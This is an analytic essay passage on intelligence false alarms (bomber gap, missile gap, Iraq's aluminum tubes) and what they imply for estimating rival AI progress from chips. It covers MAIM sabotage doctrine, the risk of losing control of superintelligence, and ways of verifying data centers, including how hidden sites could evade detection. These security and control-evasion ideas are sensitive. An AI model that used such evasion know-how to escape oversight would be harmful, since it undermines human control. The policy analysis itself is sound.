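The bomber gap, missile gap and aluminum tubes cases were all overestimates, while estimates of AI capability from chips have erred in both directions. People expected too much of Llama 4 because Meta had so many chips, and too little of DeepSeek because it seemed to have too few. Part of the contrast comes from how the cases were chosen. The three historical cases are known as false alarms, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek became famous because they were surprising. Nobody has collected a representative sample of AI forecasts based on chips.

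The pattern could still plausibly come from overestimating how much extra chips improve a model's score. Suppose an analyst assumes that ten times as many chips add 20 points, when they add only 10. If the forecast is right for a company with an average number of chips, it will be 10 points too high for a company with ten times as many and 10 points too low for one with a tenth as many.

Cold War analysts were estimating one rival's forces and assumed it wanted as large a force as it could build, so they tended to overestimate. An American analyst who relies on chip counts to judge China's best models is more likely to underestimate them, because China has fewer chips than the United States.

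## Checks that reduce false alarms

The bomber, missile and tube cases suggest six checks that help analysts tell a real program from something ordinary. Each check takes some time or lets some real programs go unnoticed. They are still better than lowering every estimate, which could prevent many false alarms but would make analysts miss more real programs.

### List the corroborating signs in advance

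Before deciding what a purchase means, analysts can list what else a real program would need and how likely they would be to notice it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that nuclear facilities tend to be large, expensive and dependent on imports. A list for Iraq written in April 2001 would have included bearings and end caps for thousands of centrifuges, and the absence of such orders would have counted from the start against the CIA's view that the aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. During the missile gap, CIA analysts made such a list and saw few of the signs on it, but the agencies had not agreed how much that should lower the forecast.

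An AI data center needs cooling units, transformers and network equipment as well as chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, suggests that the suppliers of these parts could help reveal a hidden site.

Analysts should also record how often and how thoroughly they looked. The WMD Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* describes how analysts saw more activity at suspected Iraqi chemical plants without realizing that the apparent increase might have come from the United States photographing the plants more often. Someone counting Chinese data centers could make the same mistake, because a newly discovered site may be years old.

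This check works badly against a country that makes its own parts or chooses an unexpected method, as Iraq did before 1991. The list should therefore include old and crude methods.

### Score the evidence against the best ordinary explanation

For the tubes, this check would have taken little time. Taking the rocket explanation seriously meant obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, which the CIA declined to do. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) gives another example. Tanker trucks can be used for decontamination or for putting out fires. When analysts saw them at suspected chemical weapons sites, they assumed the trucks were there for decontamination and concluded that Iraq was moving the weapons.

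In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines US analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. The next table uses invented probabilities to score four signs against both explanations.

| Sign | Chance if it is a secret AI project | Chance if it is a cloud service | Likelihood ratio |
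|---|---|---|---|
| Very large chip purchases | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Most chips at one or two sites | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Mostly chips suited to training | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Many paying customers at the new sites | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The purchases that caused the alarm do not help at all. If the signs are independent, an analyst who started at 5 percent would reach about 30 percent after the first three signs, then fall back to about 10 percent after learning about the customers.

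A government with something to hide can prepare an ordinary explanation, and a secret project could share a building with real customers. Analysts therefore have to ask how easily someone could have staged each innocent sign.

### Keep capacity, output and capability as separate numbers

In November 1957 the agencies could have reported that Soviet factories had built about 115 heavy bombers, that about 90 were in operational units, and that nobody knew how many more bombers Soviet leaders had ordered. Readers would then have seen that the forecast of 400 to 600 was mostly a guess about orders.

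The WMD Commission found a similar problem in US intelligence on Libya. Agencies correctly identified the nuclear equipment Libya had obtained but were less successful at judging how well Libya could use it. Some weapons program analysts equated buying equipment with being able to use it.

The Commission calls it "layering" when analysts build one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that some tubes are for centrifuges. If they are, the analysts see a 70 percent chance that the buyer could finish the centrifuge plant, and then a 70 percent chance that the plant would yield a bomb within the decade. Each step looks likely, but the chance of a bomb by this route is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39 percent.

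For AI, the separate numbers would be the chips a developer owns, the chips it is running, the operations in its largest training run, and the test results of the finished model. Estimating test results from training operations needs an especially wide range. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), lists the amount of computing and research needed to reach key capabilities as an open question.

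Wide ranges have a cost too, because officials may put off a decision if the range seems to permit anything.

### Put dissents and the right experts up front

The WMD Commission warned that the phrase "most agencies believe" can hide that the dissenting agency knows more about the subject. It also thought the length of the Iraq estimate encouraged officials to rely on the less carefully qualified summary. If the first page had said that the government's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, readers would have had a reason to ask who disagreed with them and why.

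But a dissent can be wrong, as the Air Force's was on Soviet missiles. DOE was right about the tubes, yet the Commission called its overall position on Iraq's nuclear program flawed because the remaining evidence for a program was too thin. The Army's rocket specialists were the recognized experts and made one of the worst mistakes. The prominence given to an agency's view should therefore depend on how relevant its expertise is and whether it has examined the particular item.

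Estimating AI capability requires different experts for different steps. A satellite analyst can judge how much cooling a building has, but someone who has trained large models can better judge whether the chips inside could work together. Consulting both takes days or weeks, but the larger risk is that officials treat any disagreement among experts as a reason to do nothing.

### Find one piece of downstream evidence before a costly response

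During the missile gap, checking for downstream evidence would have meant finding operational launch sites before expanding the American force to match a Soviet one. In Iraq, it would have meant finding a working centrifuge, or at least a plant that made centrifuges, before going to war. For AI, the best downstream evidence is a test of the model itself. If the developer has not released the model, analysts might use internal test results or the developer's record of pretraining loss.

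This check is the most likely of the six to cause a missed warning. Foreign governments learned of North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon only after it was built. The standard should therefore be higher the more serious the response, and highest for an attack, which officials cannot undo.

### Let inspectors look

UN inspectors resolved the tubes question within months of returning to Iraq, after US agencies had argued about it for more than a year and a half. The 2002 estimate held that Iraq was expanding its nuclear laboratories and factories, and President Bush spoke of rebuilding at former nuclear sites. Kerr reports that the inspectors found no sign of renewed nuclear work in the buildings Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998.

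This check was not available for the Soviet cases, because Soviet leaders rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection.

Inspections take time, expose commercial and military secrets, and can falsely reassure people if the inspectors see only what the host shows them. They also change nothing if officials have already decided what to believe, as happened with Iraq's aluminum tubes.

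### The reforms after Iraq

Congress reorganized US intelligence in 2004, creating a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. According to *Objectivity*, a page from the director's office (ODNI), the law required someone in that office to be responsible for the quality of finished analysis. In 2005, the WMD Commission (Silberman-Robb) recommended that analysts routinely generate alternative hypotheses, that some offices specialize in independent analysis, and that agencies regularly review their past work. Such reviews were badly needed because the CIA center responsible for weapons analysis had discouraged its analysts from investigating the errors on Iraq.

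The office issued common standards in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers much of the first four checks. It requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, name the signs that would change their judgment, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Without such definitions, analysts can mean very different things by the same phrase. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) gives the example of a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

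There is less evidence that the reforms make estimates more accurate. In *Better Together*, researchers had 15 people use the standards to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual graders were unreliable even after training, but the reliability of a group's combined grades was good to excellent, and the researchers recommend at least three graders for each report. Groups can therefore apply the standards consistently, but the study doesn't show that reports with high grades are more often right.

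Tests of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique closely related to the second check, have been disappointing. An analyst using the technique, which a former CIA officer designed, lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial in which half of 50 analysts learned the technique. They were no more accurate than the others. The trial was a weak test of the table itself, since 80 percent of the untrained analysts drew up a similar one on their own. The paper also reports a new experiment with 161 university students and staff. The standard layout did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes,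 but listing the hypotheses down the side did.

These experiments gave people all the evidence at the start. In the case of the tubes, the main failure was that analysts never obtained the rocket's specifications. Experiments of this kind can't show whether considering a second hypothesis would have led the analysts to look for them.

Mandel and Tetlock argue that agencies adopted such techniques because influential insiders endorsed them, not because anyone had shown they worked. They also warn that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence may just make them underconfident, which here would mean more missed warnings. They put more trust in averaging several analysts' probabilities, which cancels random errors but not shared ones.

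### Sabotaging a rival's AI project on warning signs

A false alarm would do great harm under a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state that alone built superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might dominate its rivals or lose control of the AI, and that either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb data centers. Burying a data center to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to seize a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine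 of mutual assured destruction.

MAIM conflicts directly with the fifth check because a state that waits to test a rival's superintelligence will be too late to stop it. The state has to act earlier, on evidence about chips, buildings and researchers.

Arnold's central objection in AI Frontiers is that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress, and he cites DeepSeek's success with modest resources. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report, or from one of many scattered laboratories. A state that fears both possibilities may attack on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may attack first. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, similarly argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Mazarr, in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about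 a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other and prepare attacks anyway, so they should discuss their limits and agree on a ladder of responses. They propose a red line at a large number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They add that a red line can work without being precise. It is unclear exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, but nobody has tested this.

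MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not remove the fear or the poor evidence. But it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a rival has crossed their red line, because AIs doing research can run on the same chips as AIs serving customers. Even Google has given mixed accounts of how much AI speeds up its own progress. The advice to start with mild responses helps, since a mistaken act of espionage does far less harm than a mistaken bombing.

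The possibility of covert sabotage could cause a second kind of false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which would help a saboteur avoid detection. For the same reason, a developer whose model turned out badly by chance might suspect an attack. Meta's Behemoth model disappointed its makers without any known sabotage, and in a tense standoff a similar disappointment could look like a hostile act.

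Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, and make their societies and computer systems harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. A resilient country can more safely wait for better evidence. However, Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and his approach would offer less protection if one state suddenly pulled far ahead. He also suggests hiding and dispersing AI systems, which would protect them from attack but make it harder for a rival to confirm that they are harmless.

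### Declared data centers and outside verification

Both sides of this debate want better information, and inspection is the most direct way to get it. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a developer's code and report only whether it complied, which would protect trade secrets. They call this idea speculative.

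More developed proposals would have states declare their large data centers and let outsiders check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes cameras that would show whether anyone had moved or tampered with chips, and checks for hidden rooms at declared sites. To find undeclared sites, states would use satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and news reports, and would inspect suspicious places. A country could try to avoid detection by spreading its chips over many small sites, but it would need many accomplices, and any of them might reveal the sites.

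*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on limits to pretraining compute, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a safe model in terms that inspectors could check. Inspectors can verify compliance with a compute limit without guessing how capable the model is, which is an advantage over ordinary intelligence work. However, negotiators must still guess at capability when they choose the limit, and a developer could make a better model within it by improving its data or using more reinforcement learning.

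An inspection that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to find a violation if one existed. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a hidden data center. If inspectors had a 70 percent chance of finding it and they find nothing, the probability that it exists falls to 7 percent. If they visited only declared sites and had a 20 percent chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 17 percent.

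Adding detection methods catches more violations but also produces more false alarms. Six independent methods that each have a 30 percent chance of catching a violation would together catch 88 percent of violations. If each also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent country, at least one will do so 26 percent of the time. A flag should therefore lead to an inspection rather than sabotage.

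*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model, citing the agency's discovery of undeclared Iranian enrichment sites and, in the 1990s, of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. Both were successes at detection, though North Korea responded by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later built weapons. AI inspectors would also lack one of the agency's best tools, swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material, because a finished training run leaves no similar residue.

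Getting rival states to accept inspectors at all is harder. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be slow to open their data centers without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one. The same threat could also lead a government to hide its data centers, since a rival could use an inspector's report to choose what to attack.
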